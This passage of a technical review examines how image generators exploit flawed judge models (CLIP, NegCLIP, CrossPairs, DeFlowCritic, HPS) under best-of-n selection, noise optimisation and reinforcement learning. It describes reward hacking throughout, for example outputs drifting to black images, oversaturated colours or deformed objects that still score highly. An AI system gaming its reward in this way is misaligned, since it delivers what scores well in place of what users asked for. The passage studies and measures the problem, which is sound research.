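The image-only term cancels in the subtraction, and the caption-only terms are the same for every image, so neither affects the ranking. In the worked example, *x* gets 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 and *x*′ gets 0.31 − 0.33 = −0.02, so the right image ranks higher even without retraining. Retraining raises both differences by 0.03, which leaves the order unchanged.

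This only works if the judge has a useful *m*. If the judge is blind to composition, both differences would be close to zero and the ranking would be noise. Someone also has to choose a suitable *c*′, and an image may score well for avoiding that mistake while making another. Without *a*, the judge can't reject blurred or deformed images that fit both captions equally well. Such images are exploits too, so an accurate *a* would be better than none.

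### How often a selection contains a winning exploit

Retraining may leave some exploits in place and still be useful if few of them win. Call an exploit a winning one if it outscores every good image that the search would otherwise choose from. If each draw produces one with probability *q*, the earlier calculation for 512 draws takes the general form

$$P(n)=1-(1-q)^{n}$$

Suppose that retraining reduces *q* from 0.02 to 0.004. Both values are invented.

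| Chance per draw | *n* = 50 | *n* = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.02 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| *q* = 0.004 | 18% | 87% |

Retraining raises the number of draws from 35 to 173 before the risk of selecting an exploit reaches 50%. The retrained judge therefore looks much safer with 50 draws, but with 500 it still selects an exploit for most prompts.

The formula assumes independent draws from a fixed generator. This is reasonable for best-of-*n* but not for gradient search or reinforcement learning, where the figures may be far too low.

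It also assumes the same *q* for every prompt. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range and maximum of the scores varied considerably between prompts. Some of that variation may come from *h*, which does not affect selection, but exploits are probably also more common for some prompts than for others. Suppose *q* is 0.2 for one prompt in ten and zero for the rest, which gives the same average of 0.02. With 50 draws, the search then fails on almost all of the prompts where *q* is 0.2 and none of the others, so the overall failure rate is 10% instead of 64%. Reducing *q* fivefold, to 0.04, still leaves a failure rate of 87% on those prompts, which an average over many prompts would hide.

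Finally, *q* may depend on *n*. The best good image in a set of 500 usually scores higher than the best in a set of 50, so an exploit has to score higher to win. Whether this makes the search safer depends on whether exploits tend to have a higher or lower *a* + *m* than good images. Suppose 1% of a generator's images are flawed, and the scores of flawed and good images follow normal distributions with the same spread. If flawed images score one standard deviation higher on average, there is about one flawed image for every 22 good ones at two standard deviations above the good images' average, one for every 8 at three, and one for every 3 at four, so a stronger search selects exploits more often. Retraining the judge does not change how many flawed images the generator draws, but it can change their scores. If retraining makes flawed images score one standard deviation lower on average than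 good ones, the ratio at three standard deviations becomes one to about 3,300, and it continues to fall as the search gets stronger.

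## Selection and reinforcement learning against judges trained on altered prompts

One could test whether hard negatives protect a judge from search by having CLIP and NegCLIP each choose from the same large set of generated images and having people inspect the chosen images. Nobody seems to have published such a test for NegCLIP, Structure-CLIP or TripletCLIP. Patel and colleagues, for instance, tested TripletCLIP on SugarCrepe, retrieval and ImageNet, which all use fixed images. A lack of compute is unlikely to explain the absence of such tests, because best-of-*n* involves no training and both judges can score the same stored images.

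The closest experiment uses NegCLIP to encode prompts for an image generator. Cai, Thomason and Rostami (2025), in *TNG-CLIP*, used a language model to write 2,000 prompts that exclude something, such as a woman in a car who is not holding a dog. They then tested different text encoders in the generator. With NegCLIP's encoder, 33.85% of the images showed what the prompt asked for and left out what it excluded, compared with 28.25% for CLIP's. NegCLIP never scores the images, so the experiment involves no search for high-scoring images and no scores to exploit.

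The available evidence about search comes from three newer judges whose training data include altered prompts. Two of them are vision-language models and the third is built from a generator, so the results may not carry over to a two-encoder judge like NegCLIP.

### GenEval and GenEval 2

All three studies measure success with GenEval or its successor. The original benchmark, *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), has 553 prompts, made by filling simple templates with the names of everyday objects. The prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, two to four objects of one kind, one object in a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects in different colours.

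An object detector looks for the requested objects in each image. The program then counts them or compares the positions of their centres. To check a colour, it cuts out the object, turns the background grey and uses CLIP to choose among the colour names. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt, and the overall score is the average pass rate over the six tasks.

GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while the annotators agreed with one another on 88%. CLIP's own score, with the best threshold for each task, agreed with them on 80% overall but did 22 points worse than GenEval on counting. GenEval is therefore a better check than CLIP, but it is not entirely independent of a CLIP judge, because it uses CLIP to classify colours. It also doesn't measure image quality, so it can catch exploits that fail the prompt but not those that satisfy it with a plainly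 defective image, such as a deformed dog that the detector still recognises.

GenEval's agreement with people has also got worse. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected 23,226 human judgements of images from eight generators. GenEval gave Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older generator, 44.8%, close to the 42.5% from people, but it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4% when people gave it 93.1%. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, and newer generators draw some objects in ways it does not recognise. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. It can reverse a ranking: GenEval puts Gemini 2.5 Flash Image three points below another generator, Bagel, while people put it five points above. In a more recent audit, *EPIC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong.

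The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 atoms. An atom is a single object, attribute, count or relation, so "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. Relations include verbs such as "chasing". Human annotators found that the best of the eight generators got every atom right for only 35.8% of the prompts. The automatic check, Soft-TIFA, queries a vision-language model about each atom separately and combines the answers. It scores a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which uses one question about the whole prompt.

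Drift matters less when comparing two judges that select from the same generator's images, because the detector's mistakes affect both. It matters more in reinforcement learning, which can change the style of the images and therefore the detector's accuracy.

### CrossPairs and best-of-*n*

Su and colleagues also tested popular judges on simpler facts about an image. CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored between 49% and 54% on two tests of spatial relations, where guessing would give 50%, and between 53% and 58% on a counting test. HPSv3 was better at spatial relations, but it scored 23.5 points below its base model on SugarCrepe's swaps, a larger loss than its 16.6 points on Winoground. Updating fewer of the weights during preference training, or averaging the weights with those of the original model, did not prevent this kind of loss. Training the model's own yes-or-no answers instead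 of a separate score largely prevented it, but that version was about 2 points worse at predicting human preferences.

Their judge is Qwen3-2B, a small vision-language model, with one added layer that outputs a score. They trained it on 119,765 human preferences between images and on 37,444 CrossPairs, whose altered prompts exchange attributes between objects, reverse relations such as "left" and "right", or change a count by one. They trained a control judge the same way but without the CrossPairs.

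Both judges predicted human preferences correctly 66.3% of the time. CrossPairs raised average accuracy on the tests of visual understanding from 78.4% to 85.3%, almost matching the original model's 85.4%. On spatial relations, it raised accuracy from 73.2% to 92.2% on What'sUp but lowered it from 78.9% to 74.5% on CV-Bench's relation questions.

For the search, Su and colleagues generated 50 images for each GenEval prompt and let each judge pick one. To see how the judges did with fewer images (smaller *n*), they drew 200 random subsets of the 50 and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of picked images that passed GenEval for two fast generators, SD-Turbo and FLUX.1-Schnell.

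| Judge | SD-Turbo, *n* = 4 | *n* = 16 | *n* = 50 | FLUX, *n* = 4 | *n* = 16 | *n* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.0 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 70.8 | 73.4 | 75.7 |
| PickScore | 53.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 70.1 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| HPSv3 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 62.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
| VQAScore | 53.8 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 73.1 | 75.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 54.8 | 59.0 | 62.0 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| With CrossPairs | 55.4 | 61.0 | 64.5 | 71.8 | 75.2 | 78.1 |

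The judge trained with CrossPairs was best at every *n*. At *n* = 50, it led the runner-up by 2.1 points on SD-Turbo and 2.4 on FLUX, or about a dozen of the 553 prompts in each case. The runner-up on FLUX was plain CLIP, which is surprising for a judge with compositional blindness. GenEval's colour check uses CLIP, which may have helped it there, although CLIP came last on SD-Turbo under the same check.

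The change in accuracy with *n*, the number of images to choose from, is more informative than the lead. A perfect judge can only do better as *n* grows. CLIP's accuracy on SD-Turbo stays at about 57% from 16 images to 50, so the additional images turned right choices into wrong ones about as often as the reverse. PickScore shows the same pattern on FLUX. The CrossPairs judge gains about 3 points over the same range on each generator, so there is no sign that additional images spoil more of its choices than they correct by *n* = 50.

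The average score can rise even when many of the selected images exploit the judge's errors. The images this judge picked at *n* = 50 failed GenEval 35.5% of the time on SD-Turbo and 21.9% on FLUX. Some of these prompts probably had no correct image among the 50, so even a perfect judge would have failed. For the others, the judge scored a wrong image above a correct one. Su and colleagues do not separate the two cases, which they could do by running GenEval on all 50 images. They also report no human check of the selected images.

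CrossPairs account for little of the best-of-*n* result, because the control judge was only marginally worse, and not for every generator or value of *n*. When Su and colleagues repeated the comparison with SmolVLM2, another small model, CrossPairs improved accuracy on FLUX from 72.1% to 73.7% at *n* = 50.

A second control used the same additional data, but as ordinary questions and answers rather than pairs of prompts. It did about as well as the CrossPairs judge up to *n* = 16. At *n* = 50, it reached 63.4% on SD-Turbo and 76.9% on FLUX, roughly one point less than the CrossPairs judge. The form of the data therefore seems to affect selection only slightly, though the effect grows with *n*.

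### CrossPairs and reinforcement learning

The same control performed very differently in reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 50 iterations with DiffusionNFT, drawing eight images per prompt. With the control judge as the reward, the generator's GenEval score fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. With the CrossPairs judge, the score rose to 61.5%. A second generator, SANA, reached about 56% with CrossPairs and did not improve without CrossPairs.

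This is the best evidence so far that training on altered prompts helps a judge when a generator searches for its errors. The two judges differ only in their training data. Reinforcement learning used real users' prompts from Pick-a-Pic, so the generator did not train on GenEval's templates. The generator trained with the control judge also did worse on colour, spatial relations and counting on T2I-CompBench, another set of compositional prompts. T2I-CompBench uses different models to check the images, so a quirk of GenEval's detector is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

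The split into an image-only term *a* and a matching term *m* suggests why the effect is so much larger than in best-of-*n*, though this is an inference. The candidates in best-of-*n* all come from one unchanged generator and probably look much alike, so *a* has limited influence on the choice. Reinforcement learning can shift the style of every image a little at each step, and *a* rewards the same shift whatever the prompt. CrossPairs leave *a* unconstrained, but they make *m* more accurate and probably larger relative to *a*, so more of the reward depends on following the prompt. If so, exploiting *a* becomes less rewarding but remains possible.

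The generator trained with HPSv3 shows such a drift. When asked for a flat vector logo on a white background, it produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one. Su and colleagues observe that it tends towards conventionally attractive, photorealistic faces regardless of the prompt. The generator trained with their own judge avoided this in the examples they show. For "a photo of four stop signs", only that generator drew the right number, though some of the signs are distorted, which GenEval would not penalise.

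Part of the absolute gain may be a recovery of ability that poor generator settings had hidden. Su and colleagues created a hard starting point by using only 10 denoising steps and turning off guidance, a technique that makes each image follow its prompt more closely. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, gives a GenEval score of 63% for the same generator before any such training, so the 61.5% is close to what the untrained generator can achieve with more favourable settings. The settings were the same for both judges, so they do not explain why the judges had opposite effects.

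Fifty iterations is also a short search. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that, with another judge, quality on a held-out measure rose early in training, then stalled or fell. The CrossPairs curve was still rising at iteration 50, so it doesn't show whether or when such a decline would occur. Su and colleagues give error estimates for best-of-*n* but not for reinforcement learning, and they did not systematically look for exploits.

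### DeFlowCritic: prompts with graded errors

In *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge almost entirely on altered prompts. They wrote GenEval-style prompts about counts, colours and positions and used GPT-Image-1.5 to illustrate them. They inspected the images and removed the 25–30% that were wrong or unattractive. This left 5,007 training images, each with one correct prompt and four to seven wrong ones, for a total of 30,316 wrong prompts.

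Every prompt has a target score *y* that depends on how much of it still matches the image. For an image of a pink cat and yellow scissors, the correct prompt has a target of 1. Changing one colour lowers the target to 0.75, changing both lowers it to 0.5, and replacing both objects lowers it to 0. A count that is wrong by one gets 0.75, and a wrong spatial relation gets 0.5.

In the examples Khan and colleagues give, the wrong prompts use colours that are not in the original. For "a yellow broccoli and a red tennis racket", the wrong prompt has a black broccoli and a brown racket. None of the examples swaps the two colours, so a judge could reject these prompts without checking which object has which colour. But the data also include wrong relations, such as "left of" for "above", which a judge cannot detect just by checking that the objects are present.

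The judge, DeFlowCritic, is a critic that scores an image before the generator has finished it. Generators of this type start from random noise and remove it step by step, working on a compressed version of the image called a latent. DeFlowCritic uses the layers of one such generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with small trainable additions. It reads a half-finished latent together with the prompt and outputs a score *s* between 0 and 1. The first part of its loss makes the score match the target:

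$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{level}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[y_i\log s_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-s_i)\big]$$

The second compares all pairs of prompts for the same image and penalises wrong orderings, with more weight on pairs whose targets are far apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\frac{\sum_{y_i>y_j}(y_i-y_j)\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)/\tau}\big)}{\sum_{y_i>y_j}(y_i-y_j)},\qquad \tau=0.15$$

A third part is the generator's ordinary denoising loss, applied only to the correct prompts. It keeps the adapted layers close to their original function.

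Raising every score for an image by the same amount changes the first loss, but not the ranking loss or the other losses that compare prompts for one image. The first loss is lowest when each score equals its target, so it also fixes the image's average score over its prompts, which is the image-only term *a* for those prompts. DeFlowCritic therefore constrains *a*, which NegCLIP's row-wise loss does not, but only on the training images, which all come from GPT-Image-1.5 and have passed a manual check.

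When Khan and colleagues gave every wrong prompt a target of 0 instead of a graded target, the judge still ranked the correct prompt first for 95.9% of held-out images. But it correctly ordered only 73.7% of pairs whose targets differed, compared with about 99% for the judges trained on graded targets. Many candidates in a search will be partly wrong, so a judge that distinguishes small errors from large ones gives a more useful signal.

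### What the critic did to the generator

Khan and colleagues used DeFlowCritic as the reward in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of images for each prompt (here 22) and favours those that score above the group's average. The critic scored each image at several stages of denoising instead of only scoring the final result. Training used no KL penalty and took about 90 hours on one H100 graphics card.

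The generator's GenEval score rose from 55.3% to 90.65%, but it had trained on the same kind of prompts that GenEval uses, so this mostly shows that the search worked on familiar kinds of prompts. The table gives results on prompts that neither the critic nor the generator had seen. "Fast" means training without guidance or a KL penalty. HPSv3, used here to measure image quality, is not a percentage.

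| Reward in training | GenEval 2 | T2I-CompBench++ | HPSv3 on GenEval 2 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.10 | 52.37 | 6.66 |
| GenEval's detector | 23.40 | 59.44 | 7.13 |
| GenEval's detector, fast | 22.70 | 58.64 | 4.45 |
| Detector and aesthetic score, fast | 12.50 | 55.24 | 6.89 |
| DeFlowCritic, fast | 21.44 | 59.37 | 8.07 |

DeFlowCritic raised the score on GenEval 2 by only 3.3 points. The benchmark tests similar skills, but its prompts are longer and include verbs. The detector reward did not do much better, raising the score by 5.3 points, so the small gain is not specific to a judge trained on altered prompts. Khan and colleagues did not repeat any of the runs, so the difference of about two points between the two rewards is uncertain.

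DeFlowCritic's clearest advantage is in image quality. In the same fast setting, the detector reward lowered HPSv3 from 6.66 to 4.45, while DeFlowCritic raised it to 8.07. A detector reward doesn't penalize an ugly image if the objects in it are detectable, so one would expect a generator to exploit it by producing ugly images.

The row with the aesthetic score shows the opposite error. The added reward rates how attractive an image is, regardless of the prompt. With this reward, accuracy on GenEval 2 fell below that of the untrained generator, while the aesthetic score rose from 5.51 to 6.91.

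In an ablation, reinforcement learning against two weak critics severely degraded the generator. These critics kept the generator's layers frozen and trained only a small scoring head, or that head and a few extra inputs. They ranked the correct prompt first for 27.5% to 29.2% of images. Although both critics beat the roughly 15% expected from guessing, training against them reduced GenEval 2 to 2.4% and 3.3% and made HPSv3 negative. Among much more accurate critics, raising ranking accuracy from 95.0% to 97.1% did not improve GenEval 2, which stayed at about 21.5%.

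The critic also improved other generators. Without retraining, it raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's GenEval 2 score from 19.1% to 25.8% over 440 steps. A version of the critic built on FLUX.1-dev raised that generator's score from 21.4% to 28.5% over 240 steps. The critic's gains therefore probably don't depend on one generator's peculiarities, but each result again comes from a single run.

Khan and colleagues also tried best-of-8 selection, in which they partly denoised eight candidates and finished only the one the critic scored highest. This gave 24.09% on GenEval 2, compared with 21.95% when CLIP chose among eight finished images and 18.10% for a single image. Selecting from eight improved results on these prompts more than the whole reinforcement-learning run did for the same generator. But it is a very weak search, and a lead over CLIP at *n* = 8 is little evidence of a lead at *n*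 = 500.

### An image-only preference in the critic

One experiment by Khan and colleagues comes close to measuring the image-only term directly. They took 200 images from each of three sources and kept only those that a vision-language model had judged fully correct. The critic scored each image with its own prompt.

| Source of the images | Critic's mean score | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5, as in the training data | 0.97 | 10.93 |
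| Generator after reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 10.71 |
| Generator before it | 0.82 | 9.66 |

The critic favours images that look like its training examples. If it measured only whether the prompt was satisfied, the three scores should be about equal. It learned this preference, which the losses permit, without ever seeing a worse-looking image labelled as worse. Attributing the whole difference to *a* would require the scores for wrong prompts, since the critic may also match prompts less confidently when the images are plainer. An image-only preference is still the most natural explanation.

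Given the targets and the size of the preference, an image in the favoured style with one of its two colours wrong should score about 0.75, while a correct image in the original generator's style scores 0.82 on average. The correct image still scores higher, but by only 0.07. Since these are averages, an image in the favoured style with a small error probably outscores a correct one in the original style for some prompts, and a search would select it.

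In this case the drift was mostly welcome, because careful data selection had made the training images attractive, and HPSv3 rose as the generator moved towards them. Training on images that shared an undesirable feature would presumably have rewarded that feature too, and the critic's accuracy on captions would not have revealed it. Khan and colleagues also tested the critic on 200 prompts by real users, where it ranked the correct prompt first for 88.7% of the images. But these images also came from GPT-Image-1.5, so the test varied the language of the prompts but not the style of the images.

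They report no human inspection of the generator's final images and no search for cases in which the critic and GenEval 2 disagree.

### LLaVA-Reward

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, used both kinds of hard negatives to train LLaVA-Reward, a vision-language judge also trained on human preferences from ImageReward. For each prompt and its best image, they created two wrong matches by pairing the image with the most similar other prompt in the dataset and the prompt with the most similar other image. This added 70,000 preference pairs, some of which directly train the judge to choose between images, as a search requires.

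Accuracy on MJ-Bench, a fixed test in which the judge chooses between two generated images for one prompt, rose only slightly, from 64.5% to 66.1%. Similar prompts and images from an existing collection are not minimal pairs, so a judge can often tell them apart by a difference unrelated to composition. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how to get closer pairs by changing a colour, number or spatial word in the prompt and generating an image for each version from the same starting noise.

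Zhou and colleagues searched by denoising four images at once and periodically replacing low-scoring ones with copies of high-scoring ones. With LLaVA-Reward as the judge, the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 2.1 rose from 52.1% to 62.2%, compared with 61.3% for ImageReward and 56.2% for CLIP. The score for two objects in different colours rose from 16.5% to 37.5%, but the score for positions rose only from 10.3% to 10.8%.

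The hard negatives may not have contributed to these gains. According to the training details, the judge in this experiment was trained on 136,000 of ImageReward's overall rankings, while the hard negatives were in a separate dataset for text–image alignment. The paper also reports no search using a version of the judge trained without hard negatives. Zhou and colleagues note that images produced using a judge tend to score best on that same judge, so the reward used in a search cannot also be used to check its results.

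### Checking the selected images by hand

None of these three studies had people label the images that the search selected. Bhatnagar's comparison of best-of-*n* with reinforcement learning shows how much human labelling can matter, although its judges had no special training on hard negatives. The study used 398 new prompts and two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version of it trained with GenEval's detector as the reward. A vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from the original generator. Three people then labelled these picks and single images from the trained generator, without knowing which generator had made each image.

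In the first comparison, human raters found the picked images 5.5 points less accurate than the trained generator's images. The gap was about twice as large when measured with an object detector, and there was no gap when measured with a vision-language model. The detector missed more of the original generator's correct images, while the vision-language model accepted more of the mistakes made by the picker, which was also a vision-language model.

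The CrossPairs and DeFlowCritic experiments avoid the worst form of this problem because they check each judge with a different kind of model. One used GenEval's detector to check a vision-language model's choices, and the other used a vision-language model to check the choices of a critic built from a generator. But the differences in their best-of-*n* results are about two points, smaller than the disagreement between checks in Bhatnagar's study, so the choice of check could explain them. The gap of more than 20 points between the two judges in the CrossPairs reinforcement-learning experiment is much harder to explain that way.

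Bhatnagar also reports results for a perfect picker, which chooses a correct image whenever the set contains one. It matched the trained generator with about eight images. The vision-language picker, with 16, was still 9.3 points behind the generator under a rule that required both automatic checks to pass. So for at least 9.3% of prompts, on average, the picker chose a failing image when a passing one was available. Repeating this calculation for CLIP and NegCLIP on the same stored images would show how often each picks a wrong image when a right one is available, and whether the difference between them lasts as *n* grows.

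## What stronger searches find in other judges

The searches against judges trained on altered prompts were fairly weak, and nobody looked systematically for exploits in the results. Researchers have run stronger searches against judges without such training, including CLIP, models of human preference and object detectors. These experiments show which images score highest under a stronger search, though they can't show whether hard negatives protect a judge. For each kind of exploit, we can then consider whether training on altered captions or generated images would have led the judge to reject it.

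### Selecting from dozens or hundreds of images

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) coined the term "verifier hacking" in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* to describe a search that overfits to the biases of its judge, which they call a verifier. They first noticed it with a generator that draws ImageNet classes. For each image, they generated many candidates and kept the one that CLIP, or a classifier built on DINO, assigned most confidently to the right class. With more candidates, the selected images became easier to recognise but also more alike. Both judges score one image at a time, so their scores don't reward variety. Hard negatives would not prevent this, since each selected image may still be a correct picture of its class.

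Ma and colleagues then turned to text prompts. FLUX.1-dev generated 96 candidates for each of the 200 prompts in DrawBench, a varied set of difficult prompts, and one judge picked the winner. The Aesthetic Score judge rates an image's attractiveness without receiving the prompt. As a separate check, Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the winners from 0 to 100 on five criteria, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality.

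| Judge that picked the image | Aesthetic Score | CLIP | ImageReward | Gemini's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| All three, by average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting with either Aesthetic Score or CLIP lowered the other's score by 2% or 3%. Gemini's grade still rose whichever judge was used, so verifier hacking did little overall harm at this search strength. But the average grade could hide a small loss of accuracy to the prompt. On T2I-CompBench, which measures accuracy directly, selecting with Aesthetic Score lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while selecting with CLIP raised it to 0.70.

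*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared the same judges on Infinity-2B, a generator that builds each image in 13 stages from coarse to fine. It also tested LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model fine-tuned to check images against prompts. The table gives T2I-CompBench++ scores when each judge picked the best of 195 images.

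| Judge that picked the image | Colour | Texture | Spatial relations | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Searching with CLIP as the judge improved colours and textures but not spatial relations, as expected given CLIP's compositional blindness. Ma and colleagues, however, found that CLIP raised the spatial relations score from 0.24 to 0.30 using 64 images from FLUX. This may be because FLUX more often left out one of the two objects, an error that CLIP can detect.

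Hard negatives are meant to correct errors in spatial relations, but CrossPairs improved results on only one of two spatial tests, and VisMin's generated images did not help CLIP.

Riise and colleagues also show which of 390 images each judge picked for "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat". Aesthetic Score picked an attractive image with no ring, an error that caption negatives can't correct because this judge never receives a caption. The other judges' picks followed the prompt better but had badly drawn hands. Training a judge to reject "a fluffy ring and a metallic hat" would not help with the hands, because they don't affect which caption fits.

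Beam search uses the same number of images more efficiently than best-of-*n*. It keeps several unfinished images at each stage, tries different continuations of each, and drops the ones that lead to low scores. With 390 images, beam search raised the Aesthetic Score on DrawBench from 6.06 to 7.75, while best-of-*n* raised it to 7.19. Both methods lowered the CLIP score from 0.71 to 0.67.

In a separate test of best-of-*n*, the highest score in a set of *k* images grew roughly as α log *k* + β for all three judges, up to 500 images. Each doubling of the set therefore added about the same amount to the highest score, which showed no sign of reaching a limit in that range.

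### Optimising the starting noise

Noise optimisation can find images that the generator produces too rarely for best-of-*n* to find. It repeatedly computes how a small change to the generator's random noise would affect the judge's score, then adjusts the noise to raise the score.

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested an existing method of this kind, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The prompts asked for 45 different animals, and each image went through 50 updates to raise its Aesthetic Score. GPT-4o then compared each result with an image from the original generator. The table also includes the paper's own method, also called MIRA.

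| Method | Aesthetic Score | CLIP score | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.37 | not reported | – |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

DNO raised the judge's score five times as much as best-of-50 did, yet GPT-4o preferred its images to the originals in only 19 of 45 cases. Forty-five cases are too few to conclude that the optimised images were worse, but they show no clear improvement. For the prompt "generate an image of a fly", the optimised image no longer showed a fly.

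Zhai and colleagues also used darkness as a reward, to make the exploits easy to see. DNO produced almost entirely black images, even when the prompt asked for a white cat. When they rewarded small file sizes, the images became nearly blank. These rewards and Aesthetic Score don't depend on the prompt, so the image-only term *a*(*x*) is the whole score.

A judge that takes the prompt as input also has a matching term *m*(*x*, *c*), which should fall when the cat disappears. But if *a* can rise by more than *m* falls, the search will still end at an image that doesn't match the prompt. Caption negatives may make *m* fall further, but they don't limit how much *a* can rise, and the generated images used in training rarely include a black rectangle.

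When DNO optimised images for PickScore or HPSv2, two preference judges that do take the prompt as input, the images drifted towards oversaturated colours and lost detail. DNO raised the average PickScore from 20.4 to 25.6, compared with 21.4 for best-of-50. Its HPSv2 score reached only 0.287, below the 0.321 of best-of-50, so following the gradient is not a stronger search against every judge.

MIRA restrains the search instead of changing the judge. If *z*<sub>0</sub> is the original noise and *z* the optimised noise, MIRA minimises

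$$\mathcal{L}(z,c)=-s(x,c)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x\mid z,c)\,\|\,p(x\mid z_0,c)\big)$$

The second term penalises images that the generator would be unlikely to produce from the original noise. DNO instead limits how unusual the noise may become, but Zhai and colleagues point out that a tiny change in noise can produce a very different image. They can't compute the KL term directly, so they estimate it from the generator's denoising steps. The estimate is sometimes negative, which a true KL divergence never is, and they attribute this to the small number of samples.

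In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80% of comparisons when the methods optimised Aesthetic Score, but in only 56% when they optimised HPSv2 on the larger generator SDXL. Part of MIRA's advantage is that it optimises less. Its average Aesthetic Score was below that of best-of-50, and a search without MIRA's penalty could still find everything DNO found.

### Three thousand steps of reinforcement learning

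Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps, far longer than the 50 iterations in the CrossPairs experiment. They compared four rewards: the preference judge HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a multimodal model fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt, and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. Throughout training, they also scored the images with judges that were not part of the reward.

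Each reward mainly improved measures similar to itself. With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose while measures of composition and agreement with the prompt fell, and the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. With Grounding DINO or the multimodal judge, the reward rose while preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores fell. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently with any reward. Combining rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains.

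HPS led to vivid, oversaturated scenes, and adding Grounding DINO did not fix this. Grounding DINO and the multimodal judge, each used alone, led to simple scenes with the objects in the centre.

Caption negatives would be most useful against the loss of composition under HPS, because CrossPairs turned a similar loss on GenEval into a gain. They would not address the oversaturation, because oversaturating an image doesn't change which of two captions fits it better. Image negatives would help with oversaturation only if the oversaturated images in training were usually the wrong ones.

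Hong and colleagues also used WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. For a prompt about the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, for example, the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o graded how well the images matched the intended meaning (consistency) and how realistic they looked. The table gives results for Janus-Pro with one billion (1B) and seven billion (7B) parameters.

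| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| Multimodal judge | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

The smaller generator improved in both consistency and realism with every reward, even though other metrics declined during training. The larger one got worse on both with HPS, and lost realism with Grounding DINO. A weak generator may have so much room for improvement that even a flawed judge helps it overall.

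With each of the four rewards, the images contained structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the judges detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pairing a clean image with one containing artefacts for the same prompt. A tie counts as half a correct answer when calculating accuracy.

| Judge | Accuracy | Clean image scored higher | Artefact scored higher | Tie |
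|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| Multimodal judge | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

HPS does little better than chance at scoring the clean image above the damaged one, and Aesthetic Score tends to score the images with artefacts higher. The detector and the multimodal judge rarely score the damaged image higher, but they give both images the same score in about 70% of pairs. These ties give reinforcement learning no incentive to either avoid or produce the artefact.

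It is therefore unclear how many of these artefacts the search created. Scores from ArtifactReward, a detector that Hong and colleagues built for such faults, did not improve meaningfully during training with any of the four rewards. This suggests that training failed to remove artefacts, but a rise in their number would be stronger evidence that the search created them. The smaller generator's images also became more realistic, so it is doubtful that they became more deformed overall.

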